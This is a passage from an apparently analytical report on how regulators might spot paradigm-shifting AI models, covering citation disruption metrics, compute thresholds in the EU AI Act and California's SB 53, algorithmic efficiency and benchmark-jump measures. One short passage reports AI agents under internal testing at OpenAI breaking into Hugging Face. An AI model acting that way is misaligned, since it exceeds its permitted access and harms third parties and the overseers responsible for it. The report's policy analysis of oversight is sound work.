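| n_j | the paper and at least one of its references | 5 | 15 |
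| n_k | at least one of its references but not the paper | 12 | 25 |
| Index | | −0.10 | 0.45 |

The index changes from negative to positive. In the first year, most of the authors who cite the paper are working on the same problem and also cite its sources. Eight years later it has become the standard reference, and newcomers cite it without those sources. A regulator who consulted the index after one year would have classified the paper as a small extension of earlier work. The early score is also sensitive to a few citation choices. If two of the five authors in the n_j row had left out the older references, the index would have been +0.10.

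The disruption scores of real papers also change over time. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, describe four papers whose scores researchers tracked. One score settled quickly, one took about five years, and two were still changing after 15. Liang, Jiang and Hou (2020), in *Same data may bring conflict results*, compared 646 Nobel Prize-winning papers with 653 others from the same journals. The result depended on whether they counted up to five years of citations, six to nine, or ten or more. They recommend waiting at least ten years.

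Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, explain why most scores are close to zero. They rewrite the formula as

index = d ÷ (1 + n_k ÷ (n_i + n_j)), where d = (n_i − n_j) ÷ (n_i + n_j)

The value of d depends only on the authors who cite the paper, while the divisor grows as the paper's sources are cited in work that doesn't cite the paper itself. In the invented example, d rises from −0.25 to 0.6 and the divisor falls from 2.5 to 1.33. On average, a paper's most-cited reference receives about 40% of all the citations to its references, so it strongly influences the score. Lin and colleagues conclude that the index measures whether a paper displaces that reference. For the median paper, the reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, and only about 1% of papers overtake their most-cited reference. A new paper has hardly any citations, so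 its score will usually be near zero whether it is important or not.

A paper can also be important without displacing earlier work. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA displaced a rival three-stranded model, and it scores 0.96. The first paper on the sequence of the human genome has a similar number of citations, but it built on Watson and Crick's work and scores −0.017, in the bottom 6% of papers. Wolfgang Ketterle's 1995 experiment on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that theorists had predicted 70 years earlier, scores −0.58, in the bottom 3%, though it won him a share of a Nobel Prize.

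### Do the scores match what experts think?

Researchers have checked the index against lists of papers that experts consider important or new. Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), in *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?*, used F1000Prime, a service in which biologists and doctors recommend papers and tag them as, for example, "new finding" or "confirmation". They predicted that papers with higher scores would have more of four tags that express newness, but would not have more of four other tags. The original index met five of these eight predictions across 120,179 papers.

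Guessing would get four right on average, and five or more about a third of the time. One of the failures was the "new finding" tag, which became slightly less common as the index rose. The highest-scoring paper was *Cancer statistics, 2010*, one of a series of annual reports on cancer rates. Researchers presumably cite it for a number without citing the number's source.

A variant of the index counts a later paper in n_j only if it cites at least five of the original paper's references. This variant met six of the eight expectations, still a modest result. Bornmann and colleagues also mention an earlier test that compared two novelty metrics with F1000Prime's labels. A metric derived from the method of Uzzi and colleagues mostly matched the experts' labels, but the one from Wang and colleagues did not.

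Disruption metrics did better when tested against physicists' choices. *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness with milestone assignments* (Bornmann and Tekles, 2020) examined 44,812 articles from *Physical Review Letters*, 39 of which the journal's editors later named as milestones. On average, the milestones scored about one standard deviation higher than other papers on the original disruption index, and more than two higher on the five-reference variant. On a logarithmic scale of citation counts, they scored more than three standard deviations higher. That comparison favours citations, because the editors chose the milestones with at least ten years' hindsight and may have looked at citation counts.

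Even the better measure would produce many false alarms, because fewer than one article in a thousand was a milestone. If all 39 milestones were among the 1% most cited, a regulator who flagged that 1% would have 448 articles to examine, and 409 of them (91%) would be false alarms.

Studies of Nobel Prize-winning papers disagree on whether the disruption index distinguishes breakthroughs from other work. Leibel and Bornmann report that Wu, Wang and Evans found an average score of 0.10 for prizewinning papers, which placed them in the top 2% of all papers. A later study compared 557 prizewinning papers with 557 others from the same journals and found almost identical averages, 0.236 and 0.239. The index may still be useful to historians, who can wait for the scores to stabilise and choose comparison papers from the same field and period.

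### When the records are incomplete

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science was becoming less disruptive. Between 1945 and 2010 the average disruption index for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field, and patents showed a similar pattern from 1980. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the literature grew greatly. If that is right, the base rate of such works has been falling, and the precision of any signal used to find them will have fallen too.

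Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to missing references in the databases. If a record lists no references, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so n_j and n_k are both zero and the index becomes n_i ÷ n_i, a perfect score of 1. A fault in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with perfect scores from one of the published charts. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers with perfect scores and no recorded references, and found that 93 of them cited earlier work. The share of such records fell over time, which they put down to better record-keeping. When they removed the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

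Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' own data were worse. About 20% of the critics' sample consisted of items that were not research, including obituaries, editorials and books by Dr. Seuss. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' statistical model to their original data, the index for papers still fell by 0.082, nearly the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They added that some great papers really do cite nothing, such as the 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen that raised the puzzle of quantum entanglement.

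*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, said the decline was still large and statistically significant. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, said that correcting the errors removed almost all of it. The critics had by then given their paper a more cautious title, claiming only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

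Other papers question the trend for different reasons. Reference lists have grown longer, and *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that this biases the index. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) re-analysed patents and found that the number of highly disruptive ones had risen since 1980, especially in information technology. In defence of the trend, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) points out that one sceptical study covered only 1995 to 2015, after the steepest fall, and left out papers with more than 1,000 citations.

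Park and colleagues seem to have the better case that some decline is real, since it survives their critics' own adjustments, but its size remains uncertain. Neither side disputes that a missing reference list can give an ordinary paper the highest possible score, which is more troubling for anyone trying to spot individual breakthroughs.

### Training software to predict impact

Some researchers let software learn which early features tend to precede success, instead of choosing a formula in advance. In 2021 James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described DELPHI, short for Dynamic Early-warning by Learning to Predict High Impact, in *Nature Biotechnology*. They built a network of papers, authors and other connected items from 42 biotechnology-related journals, covering 1980 to 2019. DELPHI learned from changes in this network over time to predict which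 papers would become most central to it, after adjusting for age.

In a blinded test on past papers, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 important biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. Weis and Jacobson also published a list of 50 papers from 2018 that DELPHI predicted would reach the top 1%. The list is the stronger test in principle, because nobody could have known the outcomes at the time.

Critics objected that DELPHI defines impact through citations and related links, so it may favour well-connected work over good work. If funders relied on DELPHI, the papers it selected would attract money and attention, which could help make its predictions come true.

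A result of 19 out of 20 reflects how many seminal papers a system misses, but not how many other papers it wrongly flags. Suppose 100 papers in a million are seminal, and a system catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 50,000 unimportant papers, and roughly one flag in 500 would be right. This would narrow a million papers to about 50,000 while losing only five seminal ones, but it would be little help to an official who has to justify each intervention.

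Language models can make a prediction about a paper as soon as it exists, since they need only its text. In *From Words to Worth*, Zhao, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained one on more than 12,000 titles and abstracts, each with a score calculated from the paper's citations. Its list of the 20 most promising papers scored 0.90 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is a perfect order. This is impressive for a system that uses only a title and an abstract, but citations also reflect fashion, and authors could learn to write abstracts that the system scores highly.

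Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, studied a question closer to a regulator's, which is whether a system can predict from descriptions of two AI methods which will do better on benchmarks. They trained a language model for this task and tested it on 1,585 pairs from papers that appeared after the underlying model's training data ended, so its training data could not have included the results. It chose correctly 77% of the time, while leading models without the special training did no better than chance. On questions about language processing, the system got 64% right and a group of human experts got 49%.

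Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what software can do now. But picking the better of two methods is much easier than finding one important paper among thousands, because random guessing is right half the time. Software that learns from past successes may also do worst on papers that succeed in a new way, which are the ones a regulator most wants to find.

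### From papers to AI models

All of these methods need a document, and developers often release an AI model without a full one. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method from the technical report. A novelty metric could score that report's reference list, but the list would reveal little about where the model's abilities came from. Other models come with a blog post and a summary of safety tests.

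Even when developers do publish, the disruption index is too slow to flag a breakthrough as it appears. A ten-year window for the GPT-4 report closes in 2033. Even a three-year window, the shortest that researchers have recommended, lasted until March 2026, and newer models had long replaced GPT-4 by then. The databases are also a poor fit for AI research. Lin and colleagues calculated the index for 49 million journal articles, but AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences or as preprints. The transformer paper, for example, appeared at a conference.

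If a metric had flagged the transformer paper in 2017, regulators would have had three years' warning before GPT-3. But the warning would have been about a method that hundreds of models came to use, and regulators would still have had to work out which ones to inspect. The disruption index could also miss an important model. The human genome paper extended earlier work and scored below zero. A model that applies a known method at far greater scale could score low too, though it may be the most capable of its time.

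For an AI model, the closest equivalent of a citation is a decision to build on it or to switch to it from something else. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can count some of these decisions, because model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face list many of the versions derived from it. With closed models, only the developer and its customers can see who has switched, what they used before and whether the developer's own staff have abandoned their older tools. A regulator could use those records to detect displacement within weeks, but would need access to them.

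## Does training compute pick out the models that matter?

A developer has to decide how many chips to use, and for how long, before a model exists, so training compute gives regulators more lead time than any other signal. Novelty and disruption metrics, by contrast, need a document or a trail of later work. Lawmakers in the EU and three US states have written training compute into statute.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

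The EU added a training-compute threshold partway through writing its AI Act. The original draft regulated AI systems according to what people used them for, such as hiring or medical devices. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, the arrival of ChatGPT led lawmakers to add separate rules for general-purpose models, using training compute to identify the ones that pose "systemic risk". CERRE considers this reliance on a single number a significant departure from the Act's original approach. But rules based on use are hard to apply to a model that can be used for many different things.

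Lawmakers also had a scientific reason for using training compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published "scaling laws" for language models, which showed that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows, by a roughly constant proportion for each tenfold increase. Models that predicted text better also tended to do better at other tasks, so developers kept building larger ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months.

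When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining used 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to a post by Epoch AI, an AI trends research group, and Google DeepMind staff. A single compute total therefore described nearly all the work that went into a model.

Developers can calculate the total in two ways. The first starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed actually achieved

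The second starts from the model. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. A developer can calculate this before training starts.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, gives an example of the calculation. The larger model took about 88,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips and 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The developers measured how much of the chips' peak speed they achieved at each stage of training the smaller model, and applied those figures to the larger one. If they had assumed a uniform 30% of peak speed instead, the total would have been 2.2 times smaller. The difference didn't matter for a model so far below the legal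 threshold, but for a model near it, the choice of assumption could decide whether the law applies.

Outsiders have more trouble checking the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that all three of the jurisdictions it examined rely on numbers that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is accurate, or that a developer has declared every relevant training run. Outsiders can estimate compute better than most things about a secret model because it leaves physical traces, such as chip purchases and electricity use, but these estimates can't replace an audit.

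### The lines now in law

The 10^26 FLOP threshold dates from October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order told developers to report to the government on models trained with more than that, and on models trained mainly on biological data with more than 10^23 FLOP. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the threshold. The table follows the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

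| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Regulators presume systemic risk, but the developer can rebut this |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | California's wording since March 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Matches California |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft, not law) | 10^26 | Matches California |

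A developer can rebut the EU's presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, but its ability to do so depends on what regulators can learn from developers.

California has no such flexibility. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. It must then publish a transparency report, set up channels for whistleblowers, and report safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they involve death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties.

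Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. The changes listed in a California Assembly committee analysis include raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The legislature still found, in *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

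### Getting more from the same compute

A fixed compute threshold rests on the assumption that a given amount of compute yields a given amount of capability. But algorithmic efficiency, the capability that developers get from each operation, has risen quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years. A capability that used to take 10^25 FLOP then takes about 4 × 10^23, slightly less than the larger Thomson model used. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, 88,000 chip-hours would cost about $350,000.

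Threefold a year is close to the central published estimates, but the range around them is wide. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects several. One uses the falling price of running openly published models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds an improvement of 3.22 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. An older estimate, based on 231 language models, is that the necessary pretraining compute halves every 8.4 months, an improvement of about 2.7 times a year. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

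| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Basis | Equivalent of 10^25 FLOP after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | Prices of open models, low end | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 2.7 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 5 × 10^23 |
| 3.22 | Prices of open models, central estimate | 3 × 10^23 |
| 6.75 | Prices of open models, high end | 3 × 10^22 |
| 60 | Highest estimate in *The Closing Window* | 5 × 10^19 |

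Small differences in the yearly rate compound into very large ones after three years, so a legislature cannot set a rate in law and rely on it to keep the threshold up to date. In addition, the price-based estimate measures the cost of running models, which is related to the cost of training them but not the same.

Algorithmic gains arrive unevenly, which averages hide. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tried to break down an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. At the compute levels of 2023, 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. The gains were also much larger at large scale, and for tiny models all the innovations together gave only about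 an eightfold improvement.

If that is typical, the compute threshold will be least reliable just after a change of method, when a regulator looking for a paradigm-shifting model most needs it. A new method could produce a much more capable model from the same amount of compute, so the model's training total would look ordinary.

Progress may have sped up since these estimates were made. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting text it has not seen, and is the quantity that the scaling laws describe. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's supply of chips is unlikely to have grown fast enough to explain that alone, so better methods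 or data probably account for much of it.

### Compute that counts for more, or not at all

Some of the compute used to train a model can improve it more than the rest. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it thinks OpenAI probably built by adding this kind of training to GPT-4o. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark. Part of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. Epoch AI guesses that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

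The Chinese developer DeepSeek published more about its model R1-Zero, which allows a cleaner comparison. R1-Zero scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. This stage used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, but adding it to pretraining compute treats both as equally useful. The sum may become a better measure if developers use so much compute on reinforcement learning that they exhaust the gains that require little of it. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months. That rate could not last long, because reinforcement learning would soon have used more compute than everything else developers did.

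Developers also train smaller models on the output of larger ones, which is called distillation. By imitating the large model's predictions, the small model learns more per operation than it would from ordinary text. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its compute. Companies distil models mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, trained two of its Llama 4 models partly on the output of a larger one. Most current rules count only the compute used to train the small model, although much of its ability comes from compute used earlier on the large one. New York's original law covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision.

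Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, raises a similar problem. It took about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data, but Biden's order did not. Developers also train reward models to judge answers during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI notes that existing rules leave these out.

PPC Land reports that under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on duties of its own if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. This threshold is simple to apply, but it measures the compute used for a modification rather than how much the model improved.

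Training compute does not include inference compute or reflect the tools that a finished model can use. Any model can do more when a product connects it to a web browser or a programming environment. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a model access to files and other tools, which makes it much better at programming without more training. Two products built on the same model can therefore have the same training compute but differ greatly in ability.

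OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pretraining loss as another measure of progress. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not go past each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Loss improves with better methods as well as with more compute, so it avoids part of the efficiency problem. But reinforcement learning does not affect it (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Loss also gives regulators less warning than compute, because developers can forecast it before training but can measure it only afterwards.

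### Too many models above the line

Capability per operation is rising, but more companies can also afford very large training runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

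To make the forecast, Epoch AI first extrapolated the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, improvements in hardware and the length of runs. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one roughly as they had been since 2010, and estimated how many there would be each year. In the central scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. The results are very sensitive to investment:

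| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms | about 80 | 528 |

These are counts of "notable" models, those that are widely cited, heavily used, expensive or otherwise significant. Epoch AI also counts a base model and everything its developer later makes from it as one model, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

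Most of these models will probably be false alarms. Suppose that 4 of the 30 models above 10^26 in early 2027 prove important, and that the number of important models doubles to 8 by 2030. Precision, the share of models above the threshold that prove important, would fall from about 13% to about 3% with no change in the law. It would hold up better if the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run to date. Epoch AI's central scenario has only 11 notable models above that level in 2030, although its range runs from 3 to 56. Developers would find it harder to plan around such a threshold, because a rival's training run could move it.

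### Important models below it

The other error, missing a capable model, was harder to count until recently because developers usually keep their compute secret. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and a co-discoverer of the scaling laws, said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less. They include models that pushed the frontier of capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models.

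The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov argued in a reply that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov had earlier estimated that some of the company's mid-sized models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and has now revised that down. So a well-informed outsider had put models above the legal threshold that were probably below it. Epoch AI also estimates compute when developers don't disclose it, so its counts may be too high for the same reason.

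This is the best evidence so far that the American compute threshold misses models that matter. It comes from one company, Anthropic, which has an interest in how efficient people think it is, but which also disclosed a competitive secret and argued for rules that would cover more of its own models.

A more public failure came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

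McCandlish blames this gap on the reliance on a 10^26 compute threshold, but OpenAI's request to California suggests a different cause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company, which had opposed the law, now wants it to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. It also wants developers to monitor for attempts to bypass another organisation's security. Both explanations may be partly right, but a lower compute threshold would not have triggered a report if the problem was the stage of development or the definition of an incident.

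On 18 November the state government published a report by its Government Operations Agency, with advice from four outside experts, on how to strengthen the law. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that independent testers examine models throughout training, development and use. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report also recommends wider incident reporting and state powers to order a shutdown in an emergency and to limit AI systems that design their own successors. Standards for all companies would make the compute threshold matter less, though the legislature would have to decide how much to require of companies whose models pose little risk.

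### Should the American line be 10^25?

Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation in November. David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rules would reach developers of much weaker systems. Testing, paperwork and legal advice cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so a small competitor may not be able to absorb expenses that a rich laboratory can.

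Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large firms. But the hundredfold gap is less convincing after McCandlish's statement four days later. If some frontier models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, they were less than ten times above the proposed line. IT之家 also describes Anthropic's recommendation as applying to large developers' models. McCandlish expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

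At the rate in the *Thomson* report, reaching the 10^25 FLOP line takes about 1.9 million chip-hours, which would cost around $8 million at the assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but hobbyists and most university groups could not. A revenue condition like California's would exempt most start-ups from the heaviest duties, but it would also miss a small company with a dangerous model, which is the case California's legislators had worried about.

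The two sides disagree partly because they have different aims. A regulator who worries about a particular dangerous ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, needs the compute threshold to fall as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023 should fall to about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. A regulator who wants to watch only the few largest models needs the threshold to rise with the frontier. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the same threshold should rise to about 10^27 in 2026. After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

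The Center for Data Innovation argues that a fixed compute threshold burdens harmless models and lets risky ones through. It wants Congress to direct a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. That would fit the purpose of these laws more closely, but no one can know a model's capabilities until it has been built and tested.

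### Keeping the line up to date

Article 51 lets the European Commission change its threshold by "delegated act", without a new act of parliament, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one as of April 2026. Tens of models were then expected to pass the threshold within months. The Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, and the threshold was still 10^25 when the Center for Data Innovation described it at the end of that month.

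The Commission already has advice on reviewing and enforcing the threshold. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) as one of six outside studies on general-purpose AI. The study does not represent the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews of the threshold and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also want developers to notify the regulator when they commit resources for pretraining, and clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that a run will cross the threshold. To check developers' declarations, they suggest comparing the results of different ways of measuring compute, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

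California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It can only make recommendations to the legislature. The statute tells it to consider:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies;
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply;
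- how simple it is to decide whether a model is covered;
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three criteria favour compute over almost any alternative. A benchmark score fails the first of the three because nobody can know it before training. Compute does less well on outside verification, as Nesov's estimate shows, but requiring developers to report their figures to the state, with audits, would improve that. The criteria do not include how many important models the definition misses, although the department must also recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier". To apply that phrase properly, it would have to address McCandlish's statement.

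### Compute as a first filter

People who defend compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a threshold should only pick out models that deserve a closer look. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. They also expected regulators to update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changed.

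On this view, a compute threshold is imperfect, but without one regulators would have to test every model or wait for harm. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a threshold keeps the burden low, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest this is becoming less true each year. But despite its criticisms, Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. Regulators can also compare training compute across companies, which they often cannot do with developers' own tests.

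More false alarms are tolerable when crossing a threshold has mild consequences. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about risks that can inform later policy. A false alarm therefore means some extra paperwork for a company, while missing a model that matters leaves the state without information it can't easily get any other way.

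Under those conditions the threshold should be set low. Suppose 4 of 100 large models are important. A threshold that flags 40 models, including all 4, has a precision of only 10%, but it rules out 60 models and keeps every important one for the next stage. A threshold that flags 10 models, including 2 important ones, has twice the precision but misses the other 2, which then never reach the later tests. McCandlish's statement suggests that 10^26 is now closer to the second threshold than the first. The case for 10^25 is stronger as long as the first stage requires little more than a notice and some standard tests, and it weakens as lawmakers attach heavier duties to that stage.

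A compute filter cannot show which of the flagged models is paradigm-shifting, since two models with the same total may use entirely different methods. It will also become less useful over time. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Such a chip, at an assumed 10^14 operations a second, performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If training efficiency triples every year, then in a little over seven years a year of computing on that chip will be enough to produce a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today. It may take longer, because small training runs seem to benefit less from new methods than large ones, but at the fastest published rate of improvement it would take about two years.

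## Does a jump on benchmarks reveal a turning point?

Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability, and benchmarks are the usual way to compare them. A benchmark jump, a score well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date, might reveal a paradigm-shifting model. A new record alone isn't evidence of anything unusual, because developers set one every few months.

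### Measuring a surprise

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, measured jumps in the history of technology. It took a record, such as the fastest Atlantic crossing, fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to its past values, and calculated how long that trend would have taken to reach the next record. In one extreme case, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT by weight to about twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, an increase that would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old rate of two doublings in a thousand years.

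Across 38 trends, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that were more than 100 years ahead of a clear earlier trend and five that were 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 seemed to be at least ten years ahead, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse to be sure. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the ten largest jumps. Grace treats that share as an upper limit because the researchers had chosen many of the trends on the suspicion of a jump. Only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of more than a century.

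Some of the largest jumps mattered little. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and some 400 years ahead of the trend, but it lost money for years until its owners sold it. By contrast, penicillin produced no jump in any of the syphilis trends the group examined, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current era of neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

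The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to past progress. Grace compared the *Great Eastern* with British warships, whose size had been growing faster and faster. A curve that allows for this acceleration reduces the ship's lead from about 400 years to between 11 and 13.

The same method works for AI. As an invented example, suppose that the length of task the best model can complete has been doubling every 6 months, and the record is 4 hours. Three months later a new model reaches 16 hours. If D is the doubling time and t the time since the last record,

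surprise = D × log₂(new ÷ old) − t

Going from 4 hours to 16 takes two doublings, or 12 months of progress at the old rate. It took 3 months, so the model is 9 months ahead. If the new measurement could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the surprise could be anything from 3 to 15 months:

| True value for the new model | Progress at the old rate | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 6 months | 3 months |
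| 16 hours | 12 months | 9 months |
| 32 hours | 18 months | 15 months |

The result is just as sensitive to the old rate. If the doubling time had been 3.5 months, the same 16-hour model would be only 4 months ahead. But an error that inflates both models' results by the same factor has no effect, because the formula uses only their ratio.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long people typically need to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

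To find it, METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon and a b of 0.6 would complete about 65% of two-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour ones. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be only about 48 minutes.

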